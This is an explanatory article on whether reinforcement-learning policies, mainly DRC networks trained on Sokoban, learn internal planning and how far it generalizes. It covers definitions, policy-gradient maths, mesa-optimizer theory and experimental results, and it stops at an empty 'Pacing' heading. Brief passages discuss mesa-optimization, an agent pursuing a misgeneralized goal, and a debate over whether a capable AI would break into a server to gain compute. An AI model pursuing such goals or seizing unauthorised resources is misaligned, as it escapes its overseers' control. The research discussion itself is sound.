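# Learned planning in policies trained by reinforcement learning, and how far it reaches beyond training

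## What it means for a trained policy to plan

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts in an environment, a scoring rule assigns a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This does not require showing the network a correct solution or telling it how to find one. On tasks that need foresight, the network could therefore have learned a large stock of responses to familiar situations, or a procedure for working out what to do.

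An agent rewarded over hundreds of millions of moves for solving box-pushing puzzles may later meet a puzzle whose solution resembles nothing it did during training. If it has only a stock of learned responses, it should fail, but if training has also produced a routine inside the network that works out sequences of moves before the agent makes them, it might find the solution even though no reward ever reinforced that solution. Researchers have closely studied whether such routines form in agents trained on these puzzles, and how far the routines reach beyond the problems that shaped them.

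The trained network in such a set-up is the policy. It takes in what the agent has observed and outputs a probability for each available action. The agent then samples an action, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes takes an action other than the most probable one. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, here one puzzle. The training distribution is the range of situations that the training episodes come from.

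Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present move onward, with distant rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Here R_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1. Guez, Mirza and colleagues set γ to 0.97 in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), the DeepMind paper that started this line of work. With that value, a reward thirty steps away counts for about 40 per cent as much as an immediate one. The update rule, a policy gradient, makes sampled actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse.

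### Sokoban

Sokoban is a Japanese computer game from the early 1980s in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, across a grid of floor and walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. If a wall or another box is there, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

The ban on pulling makes many mistakes permanent. A box pushed into a corner can never leave it, so the puzzle is lost unless the corner is a target. A box against a long wall can slide along it but cannot come away from it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with puzzle size, and no one knows an efficient method that solves every puzzle.

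In the scoring that Guez and colleagues used, finishing a puzzle earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing it off again loses 1, and every move loses a hundredth of a point. An episode lasts at most 120 moves. The single points give an agent a reward to learn from long before it can finish a puzzle, but they also reward greed. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of puzzles that a greedy player can't finish. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box stands next to a second target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the far box or earn the 10 points for finishing. The player has to push the near box out of the way, enter the corridor, push the far box onto its target,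 and come back for the near one.

The greedy push is still the worse choice after discounting. If the puzzle takes thirty moves, the 10 points are worth about 4 at the start, compared with 1 for the push. But an agent could come to avoid that push in two ways that look the same from the outside. It could follow the consequences several moves ahead, or it could have met enough plugged corridors in training to have learned that this arrangement is bad.

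The Sokoban studies share Boxoban, a collection of randomly generated levels released by Guez and colleagues. Each level is a 10×10 board with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, so the playable area is 8×8. The standard training set contains 900,000 levels, and another 100,000 are used for testing. Guez and colleagues also made two harder sets. The medium set contains only levels that a trained network failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a stronger network, trained on easy and medium levels together, failed to solve in ten attempts.

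### A network with no planner built in

The network at the centre of these studies is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, also the work of Guez and colleagues. A ConvLSTM is a memory laid out like the board. Each layer holds a few dozen numbers for every square and updates them from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, while a shortcut spreads a summary of the whole board to every position. The version called DRC(3,3) stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. If i_t is the encoded picture of the board at step t, s_t the contents of the memory, and f one pass through the three layers, then

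s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

Information thus goes through nine layers of computation per move, and the memory carries over, so a computation can continue across several moves. A small final network turns the result into move probabilities and an estimate of future return. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) count about 1.29 million weights in the DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues had reported about 2.04 million. After corresponding with them, Taufeeque and colleagues attributed some of the original figures to a typographical error.

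The DRC is a model-free agent, meaning that its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through moves. It is usually contrasted with MuZero, another DeepMind system, which learns an explicit model of its environment. Before each move, a hand-written algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search uses that model to compare lines of play, so MuZero plans because its programmers built planning in. Any planner in a DRC would be a learned planner, one that training produced inside the weights, and researchers would have to find it there.

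### Three definitions of planning

Many textbook definitions of planning require deliberation with a model, in which the agent simulates possible futures and picks the actions that lead to good ones. If the model must be explicit, a model-free agent cannot plan by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. Guez and colleagues questioned this requirement with a thought experiment about a deep network that has learned, from examples, to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. The network's choices show all the foresight of the original program, and the question is whether a definition should exclude it because of how it works internally.

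They defined planning by its effects and looked for those effects in behaviour. A planner should generalize across a huge range of situations, because it can work out answers that a simpler network would have to store. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of a game like chess are far easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also do better with more time. To test this last property in Sokoban, experimenters add thinking steps at the start of an episode, during which the agent stays put while the network keeps computing on the same board.

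This definition is useful because anyone can apply it without examining the network's internals. But all these properties come in degrees, with no agreed threshold, and something other than planning might produce them. For instance, a recurrent network begins each puzzle with an empty memory and could need a few passes just to process the board. Bush and colleagues raised the broader concern that complicated learned heuristics might produce the DRC's apparent planning.

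Their own definition is therefore based on what happens inside the agent. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent does not need a separate, explicit model to make these predictions. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, not the use of a model during training to improve the policy. To find plans, Bush and colleagues train linear probes, simple classifiers that read a given piece of information from the network's activations. To show that the plans influence behaviour, they intervene by editing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

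Taufeeque and colleagues split the matter differently, into having a plan and performing search. A plan in their bare sense is just the sequence of actions that the agent will take, which any agent has. The work is done by the requirement that the network represent it causally. Write z_t for the network's activations now, s_k for some later state of the puzzle, a_k for the action the agent takes there, and m for a simple readout such as a linear probe. The plan is causally represented if

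a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k)

holds on average for later steps k, and goes on holding when an experimenter alters z_t. The first half says that the readout predicts what the agent will do; the second, that changing what the readout finds also changes what the agent does. Search asks for more. The network must generate several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

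A network can meet some of these definitions without meeting others. Suppose a puzzle has one box, one target and two open routes between them, a direct one of five pushes and a detour of nine. A network solves it by growing a single chain of planned pushes from the box, one square per pass, always towards the target and bending where a wall is in the way. Thinking steps let the chain grow longer before the first move, so extra time helps, and the same rule works on new boards. The network would therefore do well on the behavioural tests. A probe can read the chain, and editing the chain changes where the box goes, so the plan is causally represented. But the network does not search, because it never represents the detour and so has no alternative routes to compare.

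Bush and colleagues require a planner to evaluate its plan, and whether this network does so depends on how strictly one reads "evaluate". The chain bends at a wall in response to a predicted consequence of pushing straight on, but the network never scores the finished chain. Suppose a second network pushes the box along the same five squares, but chooses them by laying out both routes, counting the pushes and keeping the shorter route, all in a single pass. This network searches in the full sense, yet it would fail one of Guez and colleagues' tests because it gains nothing from thinking steps.

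The difference has already led to a disagreement about real networks. Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm in their DRC as resembling a search from boxes and targets at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that theirs does not search by comparing plans. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about terminology.

### The parts of a planner

A planner must contain three parts: a proposal step that suggests candidate actions, a transition model that predicts what those actions would lead to, and an evaluator that scores the results. In the corridor puzzle, the proposal step suggests two pushes for the near box, one onto its target and one out of the way. The transition model predicts that the first push would leave a box filling the corridor's mouth. The evaluator scores that position as lost, despite the point already earned.

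In MuZero these are separate components by design, but training does not necessarily separate them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a recurrent Sokoban network and found weights that encode the change in position each move causes, which is part of a transition model. The same weights extend a planned route square by square, which looks like a proposal step. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it from the obstacle and erase its last steps. This could be called a rudimentary evaluator, though it falls some way short of scoring a whole plan.

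Each part can also be general or narrow independently of the others. An agent might correctly predict the result of every push on any board and still fail the corridor puzzle because its proposal step only suggests pushes that bring a box nearer to a target. Neither better prediction nor more time would help it. Another agent might propose the sideways push but discard it because its evaluator only counts boxes on targets.

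### Three grades of novelty

A puzzle can be new to an agent in different ways. The mildest is a new instance, such as another 10×10 board with four boxes from the same generator that was not among the 900,000 training boards. A new size is a larger or longer version of the familiar problem. Guez and colleagues tried boards with up to seven boxes after training on four, and Taufeeque and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, tried boards bigger than 10×10. The furthest step is a puzzle that requires a new kind of strategy, unlike any the agent used in training.

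Sokoban can illustrate that last grade, but only with a made-up case. Suppose the agent could solve every training level by pushing each box to a target and leaving it there. Then it meets a level in which it must push a box onto a target, later push it off to let another box through, and finally push it back. The agent was never rewarded for this manoeuvre in training, and it loses a point when it pushes the box off the target.

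The real training set is not separated so cleanly. Its levels come from a random generator and surely include many kinds of manoeuvre. The medium and hard sets do not isolate new kinds, because Guez and colleagues filtered levels by whether a network failed to solve them, regardless of why it failed. A hard level may require an unfamiliar idea or, equally, a familiar one carried through more moves without a mistake.

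In a paper, "generalizes" can refer to any of these grades. Guez and colleagues use the word mainly for unseen levels and use "extrapolation" when they add boxes. A network may well generalize at one grade but not another. For example, a network with a sound transition model and a small repertoire of proposals could solve new and larger boards as long as the manoeuvres it had already used sufficed, but never produce a new one.

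## Why rewarding executed plans could train a general planner, and what could keep it narrow

If a policy pushed a box off its target to clear a path, and had never done so in training, it would be using a strategy that no reward had reinforced. On one view of reinforcement learning, this should not happen, because training adjusts the policy only in response to actions the agent took. Whether it can happen depends on what each adjustment changes inside the network.

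### What one update reinforces

Write π_θ(a | o) for the probability that a policy with weights θ gives to action a when it observes o. Once the agent has sampled an action and collected the return G that followed, the basic policy gradient changes the weights by

Δθ = α (G − b) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | o).

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The baseline b is an estimate of the return the agent could have expected anyway. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of the sampled action fastest. The weights move in that direction if G − b is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Each move in an episode adds one such term to the update. *Is temporal discounting all you need?* (2022), a blog post about assigning credit to actions, gives the same sum without a baseline. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update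 unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

The smallest useful example is a table with one situation and three actions, A, B and C. Each action has a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If all three scores are zero, each action has a probability of one third. When the agent samples A, the gradient for A's score is 1 minus A's probability, and the gradient for each other score is minus that action's probability. If the return exceeds the baseline by 1 and the learning rate is 1, A's score rises by two thirds and the scores of B and C each fall by one third. The new probabilities are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

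The update would have been the same even if C's reward had been ten times A's, because it does not depend on C's reward. If A's return had been 1 below the baseline, A's probability would have dropped to about 0.16, and B's and C's would have risen to about 0.42 each. An untried action can therefore become more likely when another action does badly, but B and C gain equally whatever their rewards, and the agent has to sample C before an update can reinforce it specifically.

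This argument is decisive for a table, where each situation has its own row of scores. An update to one row leaves the others unchanged, and the agent has no experience to draw on for an action it has never tried in a given situation. But a neural network uses the same weights to compute its response to every situation, so an update that makes one push more likely on one board also shifts the probabilities on boards the agent has never seen. The size and direction of that shift depend on what the weights compute.

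### A planner with one adjustable weight

Now suppose that the policy contains two ways of choosing its moves. One is an internal search, which earns a reward of 1 on the training levels. The other is a reflex, a stored response that earns 0.5. A single weight w decides between them, so that the policy uses search with probability

s(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

This is the logistic function, which rises from near 0 when w is very negative to near 1 when w is large. At w = 0 the policy uses search half the time.

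The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5 s(w). Its gradient with respect to w is 0.5 s(w)(1 − s(w)), which is 0.125 at w = 0. Individual episodes give the same value there if the baseline is the average reward of 0.75. An episode of search contributes (1 − 0.75) × 0.5 = 0.125, and an episode of reflex contributes (0.5 − 0.75) × (−0.5) = 0.125. Search's above-average reward and the reflex's below-average reward therefore both increase w. If training follows the average gradient with a learning rate of 1, w reaches 3 after about fifty updates, and the policy then uses search about 95 per cent of the time.

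The policy is now given a level whose best route goes through a door, though it never used a door in training. If its search proposes going through the door, correctly predicts what happens next, and scores that route highest, the policy takes the route about 95 per cent of the time, starting with the first attempt. It was never rewarded for using a door, but the rewards in training strengthened its use of search, which produced the route.

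If the search does not propose doors and the reflex does not find the route by chance, the policy never takes that route. More training on the old levels does not change this. Even at w = 6, where the policy searches 99.8 per cent of the time, it never goes through the door. In intermediate cases the probabilities multiply, so a search that proposes the door in one run out of ten yields the route about 9.5 per cent of the time, however well it models and scores doors. Rewarding executed plans can therefore strengthen a routine that later produces plans unlike any that were rewarded, but the planner's weakest part limits what the routine can produce.

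The example makes three assumptions. First, it starts with a working search, which training would have to build in a real network from weights that initially do nothing useful. Second, search earns more than the reflex on the training levels. The gradient is s(w)(1 − s(w)) times the difference between the two rewards, so w would not have changed if the reflex had also earned 1. Third, one weight governs every level. A real network could learn to search only in familiar settings, such as levels with four boxes and no doors, and its behaviour on the new level would then depend on weights that training had hardly changed.

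### Plans that never reach the environment

An agent that compares five routes and follows one receives a return only for the one it follows. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, makes the related point that agents with an explicit planner cannot run hypothetical plans through the true reward function. They learn about that function only by observing the rewards it gives. An agent has to score the plans it considers but does not carry out with its own evaluator, which makes predictions based on past rewards.

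The update also affects the weights that scored the rejected routes. Those scores helped set the probability of the chosen route, so the gradient runs through them, much as it did through the scores of B and C in the table. But the formula includes only the return from the route the agent followed.

This corrects the evaluator's overestimates more reliably than its underestimates. If it overrates a plan, the agent carries the plan out, gets a lower return than expected, and the update makes the plan less likely. If it underrates a plan, the agent doesn't try it, so there is no return to correct the low score. An agent that wrongly gave the sideways push in the corridor puzzle a low score could keep plugging the corridor for a long time, until it sampled the push by chance or training on other levels happened to improve the same evaluator.

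Random sampling rarely produces a strategy that takes many moves. If each of ten necessary moves has a probability of one quarter, the whole sequence comes up about once in a million attempts. A planner can make the sequence more likely by putting it together internally and then carrying it out as a unit. Once the agent has carried it out, the return reinforces or discourages it like any other behaviour. A planner that forms midway through training can therefore introduce strategies that random variation would almost never have reached.

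The list of strategies "seen in training" therefore grows as the agent gets better at proposing plans, and the designers do not fix it when they choose the levels. This makes the third grade of novelty hard to establish, because an agent that surprises its designers in a test may have used the same trick thousands of times in the second half of training. Training also corrects some bad plans that an early planner would have produced. This correction stops when training stops. If the weights are then frozen, the success or failure of a new plan does not change the policy.

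### When training favours search

The door example assumes a search routine. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known theoretical case for expecting training to produce one. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that meets this definition, and some researchers have since applied the term to the Sokoban network. Because the definition concerns internal structure, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, since it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

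Their main argument is about variety. Training can prepare a response for every situation in advance, or it can produce a network that works out a response when the situation arises. They measure both kinds of work in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Equipping the network to do x bits of search at run time costs f(x) of the training bits, and training divides the remainder among the N situations. The network's own search goes entirely into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore gets

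(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

As long as training bits remain, the best x is the point where one more bit of search takes exactly N bits of training. More varied environments can therefore justify putting more training into search. As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits that each situation receives. With 100 situations, it supplies 50 of 125. With 200, it supplies all 100, and no training bits are left for tuning responses.

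Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. The 900,000 standard training levels in Boxoban do not fit that assumption. They share corridors, corners and long walls, so a rule of thumb learned on one level helps on thousands of others. The effective N is therefore much smaller than the number of levels, and nobody has a way to measure it. Variety favours search in the model, but the model cannot be used to tell whether a particular training set is varied enough.

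A separate argument, based on compression, suggests that much less varied training could produce a general planner. A general path-finding procedure takes far less description than a list of every turn through one long maze. A training process with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might therefore learn a procedure that solves every maze after training on only one. Gradient descent does not pick the shortest program that fits, though neural networks do tend towards simple functions. Hubinger and colleagues thought it unclear how strongly realistic training methods would select for search.

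Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might not produce a general planner. Training changes weights in small steps that improve performance, so it can reach an algorithm only if performance more or less keeps improving along the way, and half a search procedure may be no better than none. The network also needs enough capacity to represent the procedure and enough time to run it, and any penalty on running time favours stored heuristics. Memory eases the time limit, because a network that can save intermediate results can continue a computation later. The DRC has such a memory and no penalty on computation, so it is a fairly favourable case for learning to plan. But for many of the models of 2019, they expected most of the optimization to happen during training and leave behind a collection of well-tuned heuristics.

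Byrnes is confident about planning only where programmers have built it in, as in model-based systems such as MuZero. He writes that a model-free agent might or might not plan, depending on the details of its architecture. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he credits the human brain's model-based learning with "out-of-the-box plans that lead to high reward on the first try". People do sometimes succeed on the first try with a plan they were never rewarded for, so some learning systems can reach the third grade of novelty. But because Byrnes treats the brain's learning as model-based, this example doesn't settle what a policy gradient will build in a network that starts without a planner. He also notes that reinforcement learning does not generally find the best possible policy in a complex environment, so training may not find a general planner even though one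 would earn more reward.

Building a planner into an agent does not guarantee that it will generalize widely either. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* examined agents with explicit planning and found that planning can make up for small shifts away from the training distribution when the model is good enough, but did not by itself produce strong generalization to new variations of the environment. Looking only two steps ahead was often enough for high reward, even in Go, so good performance on a hard game does not show that the agent searches deeply. This fits the door example, in which more search did not help with a part that training had left undeveloped.

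### How far a reinforced routine carries over

The case for narrowness starts from the update formula. One version of the case comes from a dispute about what trained agents come to pursue, recorded in the online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Alex Turner had argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimizes for. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that it is for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

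Turner's reason is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In one of his examples, an agent earns reward for putting trash in a bin, and the update strengthens the computations it used to recognise trash and steer towards the bin. If the agent was not considering the reward signal, the update does not strengthen any concern for reward. He argues that proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the best policy do not support the opposite view, because their conditions fail in the real world, where no sensible agent explores every action.

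Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to reward, and planning can be one of them. If the agent reached the bin by comparing routes, the update strengthens route comparison along with the final movements. According to the sampled-behaviour argument, a manoeuvre that the agent never carried out led to no reward, so nothing reinforced it. This appears to favour narrow policies, and it holds for the unused manoeuvre taken on its own, but it leaves open whether a strengthened planning routine can generate that manoeuvre.

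Turner's account is compatible with this. He expects the computations that put trash away to activate in a broad range of situations and steer the agent towards futures in which the trash is gone. He also suggests that updates generalize along existing concepts, so someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. He disputes the assumption that a trained agent's planning must aim at reward, but he does not deny that reinforcement can produce an agent that plans.

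The dispute between Turner and gwern is therefore largely about the evaluator. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In training, aiming for red things earns as much reward as aiming for doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might navigate expertly to the red objects. Its ability to find routes would have carried over intact, but its evaluator would have ranked the wrong destination first. Someone watching only the agent's behavior could easily mistake this for a failure to plan.

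Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss the proposal step in *Context dependent consequentialism*, where they debate whether an AI system that could carry out a six-month research project would also think of breaking into a server to get more computing power. They place algorithms on a spectrum from replaying memorised plans to working out every action on the spot by reasoning backwards from the goal. Mattmacdermott expects a capable system to combine familiar tactics in new ways, but a tactic missing from its training data might never occur to it, even if it knew how to carry it out. On this view, what a system knows is separate from what it considers when planning, and one system could use look-ahead for chess while repeating jokes it had heard.

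Gillen replies that research requires the habit of noticing when knowledge is missing, getting it and then planning with it. A system that had practised this in thousands of contexts would have learned to widen its range of options, and it would be odd if the habit failed only for servers. He adds that any really novel research project contains more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the break-in does. Mattmacdermott has no refutation but questions whether an intuitive sense of "different" matches how a trained network generalizes. Gillen agrees that the point needs a better justification.

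Gillen's argument assumes a system that already does novel research, and its strength depends on the variety of obstacles the system would have had to overcome to do that work. Sokoban doesn't require an agent to handle comparable variety. Every board has the same four moves, and an agent never has to discover a new kind of action to finish a level. Training on such a task could produce an excellent planner over pushes whose proposal step is useless for anything else. Expecting broader planning ability would require evidence that the routine for proposing pushes can also be used to propose other kinds of actions.

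### What a general agent must know about its environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Researchers use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), which corresponds to a planner's transition model.

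Their environments have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, the probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal as part of its input and chooses its actions deterministically. Goals can consist of a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or of a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1 allows it to fall short by a tenth. Let P be a true transition probability and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the agent's policy. Then, for n greater than 1,

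|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The extraction works by having the agent choose between pairs of goals. To estimate how often an action opens a gate, for example, an experimenter could offer one goal that requires the gate to open at most thirty times in a hundred tries and another that requires it to open more often than that. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. The experimenter can then vary the threshold and estimate how often the action works from the point where the agent's choice switches. The method uses only the agent's choices and doesn't require access to its activations.

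For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.075 at 101 and 0.024 at 1,001. Long goals constrain the model tightly even for a poor agent. With δ = 0.9, which means the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the bound at a depth of 1,001 is still 0.07. But for a rare transition with a probability of 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 has a bound of about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen at all. The guarantee would not cover a new strategy that depended on such an event.

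Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. The need for a model comes from goals that take several steps. They then trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

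This does not imply that training on one task yields a general planner, because the theorem starts with a general agent and derives that it must have a model. That agent already performs well on many goals that it receives as inputs, whereas the usual Sokoban agent has the same goal in every episode and no input for specifying another. Sokoban also violates the theorem's requirement that every state be reachable from every other, since a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out. The theorem also shows only that the policy as a whole encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, a limit that Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A policy could encode accurate transition probabilities through a vast number of well-tuned responses, without planning.

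The proof requires only competence at a small set of n simple either-or goals, which is less than the theorem's wording suggests. Richens and colleagues therefore propose that mastering a few simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent the knowledge to generalize to any task in the same environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that agents less general than the original theorem assumed already contain enough information to reconstruct a model. These results give more reason to expect a good transition model in an agent with several goals. The agent would still need a separate proposal step that puts the model to new uses, as did the policy that never proposed the door.

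The theorem also applies only to new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues combine it with an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt to show that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge, including which variables cause which. An agent could know enough to reach any arrangement of boxes under the usual rules, but not enough to adapt when the rules change.

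## Behavioural tests of planning in Sokoban agents

None of these arguments establishes what a particular network will learn in training. Experiments on this question start with Guez and colleagues, who trained the DRC and several rival networks on Sokoban and compared them on levels outside the training set.

### Success on unseen levels

Each network trained on the 900,000 standard Boxoban levels with an actor-critic method, a policy gradient method that uses the network's own estimate of future return as the baseline. Training ran for a billion moves, enough to play each level at least nine times on average. The table gives the share of test levels each network solved early in training and at the end.

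| Network | Design | After 20 million moves | After 1 billion moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Memory laid out like the board, three layers run three times per move | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | Fewer refinements, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learns a model of the game and simulates 15 moves ahead | 21% | 84% |
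| LSTM(3,3) | Memory held as a flat list of numbers | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a small search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Layers arranged like a route-finding algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning structure (I2A, ATreeC and VIN) all did worse than a plain convolutional network. I2A had solved 90 per cent of levels in its original publication, but there it trained on an unlimited supply of new levels and started with a pretrained model of the game. Built-in structure helped where it matched the task. On a simple task of finding paths through 32×32 mazes, VIN solved 80 per cent after a million moves and the DRC 30 per cent, although the DRC was slightly ahead by ten million.

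The DRC's score does not by itself show that it plans, because a ResNet also solves 96 per cent of new levels. The ResNet passes the board once through a fixed series of layers and picks a move. It keeps nothing for the next move, so it cannot work on a plan over time. Its score is consistent with two explanations. Either a good stock of learned responses is enough for most Boxoban levels, or the ResNet works out a plan afresh at every move. The second is plausible because linear probes can predict the ResNet's later box pushes from its activations. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) reports this finding and is another version of the 2024 replication by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues.

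Guez and colleagues also expected a planner to learn from few examples. They retrained the DRC(3,3), and a smaller DRC(1,1) with one layer run once per move, on only 10,000 levels. The larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller one 33.5 points worse. If the networks were mostly memorizing, the larger one should have had the bigger gap, since it has more room to memorize. But the larger network also generalized better when both learned by imitating an expert's moves, without any reward, so at least part of its advantage comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

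The DRC's lead over the ResNet is larger on harder levels, but this does not establish that it has a special talent for hard problems. In the replication, the DRC(3,3) solved 99.3 per cent of standard test levels and 42.8 per cent of the hard set, against 97.9 and 26.2 per cent for the ResNet. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also compared versions of both networks saved at different points in training. They found that a DRC and a ResNet that were equally good on standard levels were about equally good on hard ones, so the DRC's lead on hard levels is about what its better performance on standard levels would predict.

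Running the same layers repeatedly does not seem essential either. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and runs each once per move. It learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) at first, but after a billion moves on medium levels it solved 94 per cent of them, compared with 91.5 per cent for the DRC(3,3). The DRC(9,1) also solved 80 per cent of the hard set in under 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search guided by a small DRC took ten hours but solved 94 per cent, including many levels that the DRC(9,1) did not solve.

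### More time before the first move

An agent that relies on stored responses should gain little from extra time on the same board, whereas one that is still computing what to do should gain something. Guez and colleagues therefore gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. Success on medium levels rose by about 5 per cent for the DRC networks but did not improve for a simple LSTM. The LSTM also has a memory, so memory alone does not produce the effect.

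Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test on 50,000 medium levels with a DRC(3,3) that had trained for two billion moves on the standard set. They tried up to sixteen thinking steps. The network solved 76.6 per cent of the levels with no thinking steps and 81.3 per cent with six, which removed about a fifth of its failures. The only difference between the two conditions was six more rounds of nine layers each, with the same weights.

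Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Pacing Outside the Box* that the network's success rate peaked at six thinking steps, then levelled off or declined slightly. With six steps, 6.87 per cent of all levels went from failed to solved and 2.23 per cent went from solved to failed, so the network lost roughly one level for every three it gained. The levels it solved both with and without the thinking steps included 18.98 per cent of all levels where the steps raised its return and 5.26 per cent where they lowered it. The return did not change in about half of all levels.

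Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest solution to each level. These solutions were longer on average for levels that the network needed more thinking steps to solve. The number of thinking steps was only weakly and noisily related to the number of positions A* had to examine, which is closer to a measure of how many alternatives a puzzle presents. The researchers suspect that A* and the network use different rules of thumb, so a level that makes A* search widely may not be hard for the network. Another possible explanation is that the network spends its extra time extending long routes more than comparing many of them. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

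### Fewer premature pushes

One level shows how the agent can use thinking steps. Without them, it first pushes one box a square to the right. It then goes back for a second box, but by then a third can no longer reach its target, so the level can't be solved. With six thinking steps, the agent starts with the second box and solves the level. The first push in the failed attempt is the same kind of mistake as plugging the corridor in the earlier example.

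To see whether this was typical, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when the agent got each box onto a target. Across all levels, thinking steps made every box arrive sooner. But on the levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, the first three boxes arrived later and the fourth arrived earlier. The delay to the first three is more informative than the fourth box's earlier arrival, because the agent by definition never finished these levels without thinking steps. With more computation, the agent stopped collecting early points in ways that kept it from solving the whole puzzle.

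Garriga-Alonso and colleagues hypothesise that such haste may even be a good policy on average. The agent loses points for every move, and finishing a level is worth less the later it happens, so an agent that acts at once and occasionally ruins a level could earn more than one that always deliberates. If this is right, training gave the agent no strong incentive to avoid some of the failures that thinking steps repair.

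Extra thinking steps did not always improve the agent's play. In another level, it found essentially the same solution with and without them, but after thinking it went to a distant box first and wasted moves walking back.

### When the effect appears in training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues saved the network at intervals and tested each version with and without thinking steps to see when the benefit arose. The benefit was already strong by 70 million moves, about 3.5 per cent of the way through training. By then the agent had seen each training level no more than a few times on average, so the benefit is very unlikely to have depended on memories of individual boards. Bush and colleagues found that the internal plans they could read from a DRC emerged at about the same stage as its ability to use extra time.

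The benefit of thinking steps then kept growing on hard levels until the end of training, but slowly shrank on medium levels. The decline could mean that, with practice, the network was gradually replacing computation with stored responses. Its success rate on medium levels also rose, from 47.9 per cent after 100 million moves to 76.6 per cent at the end, so there were fewer failures left for thinking steps to fix. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest another reason, that the agent had learned to take the extra time on its own.

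### Pacing

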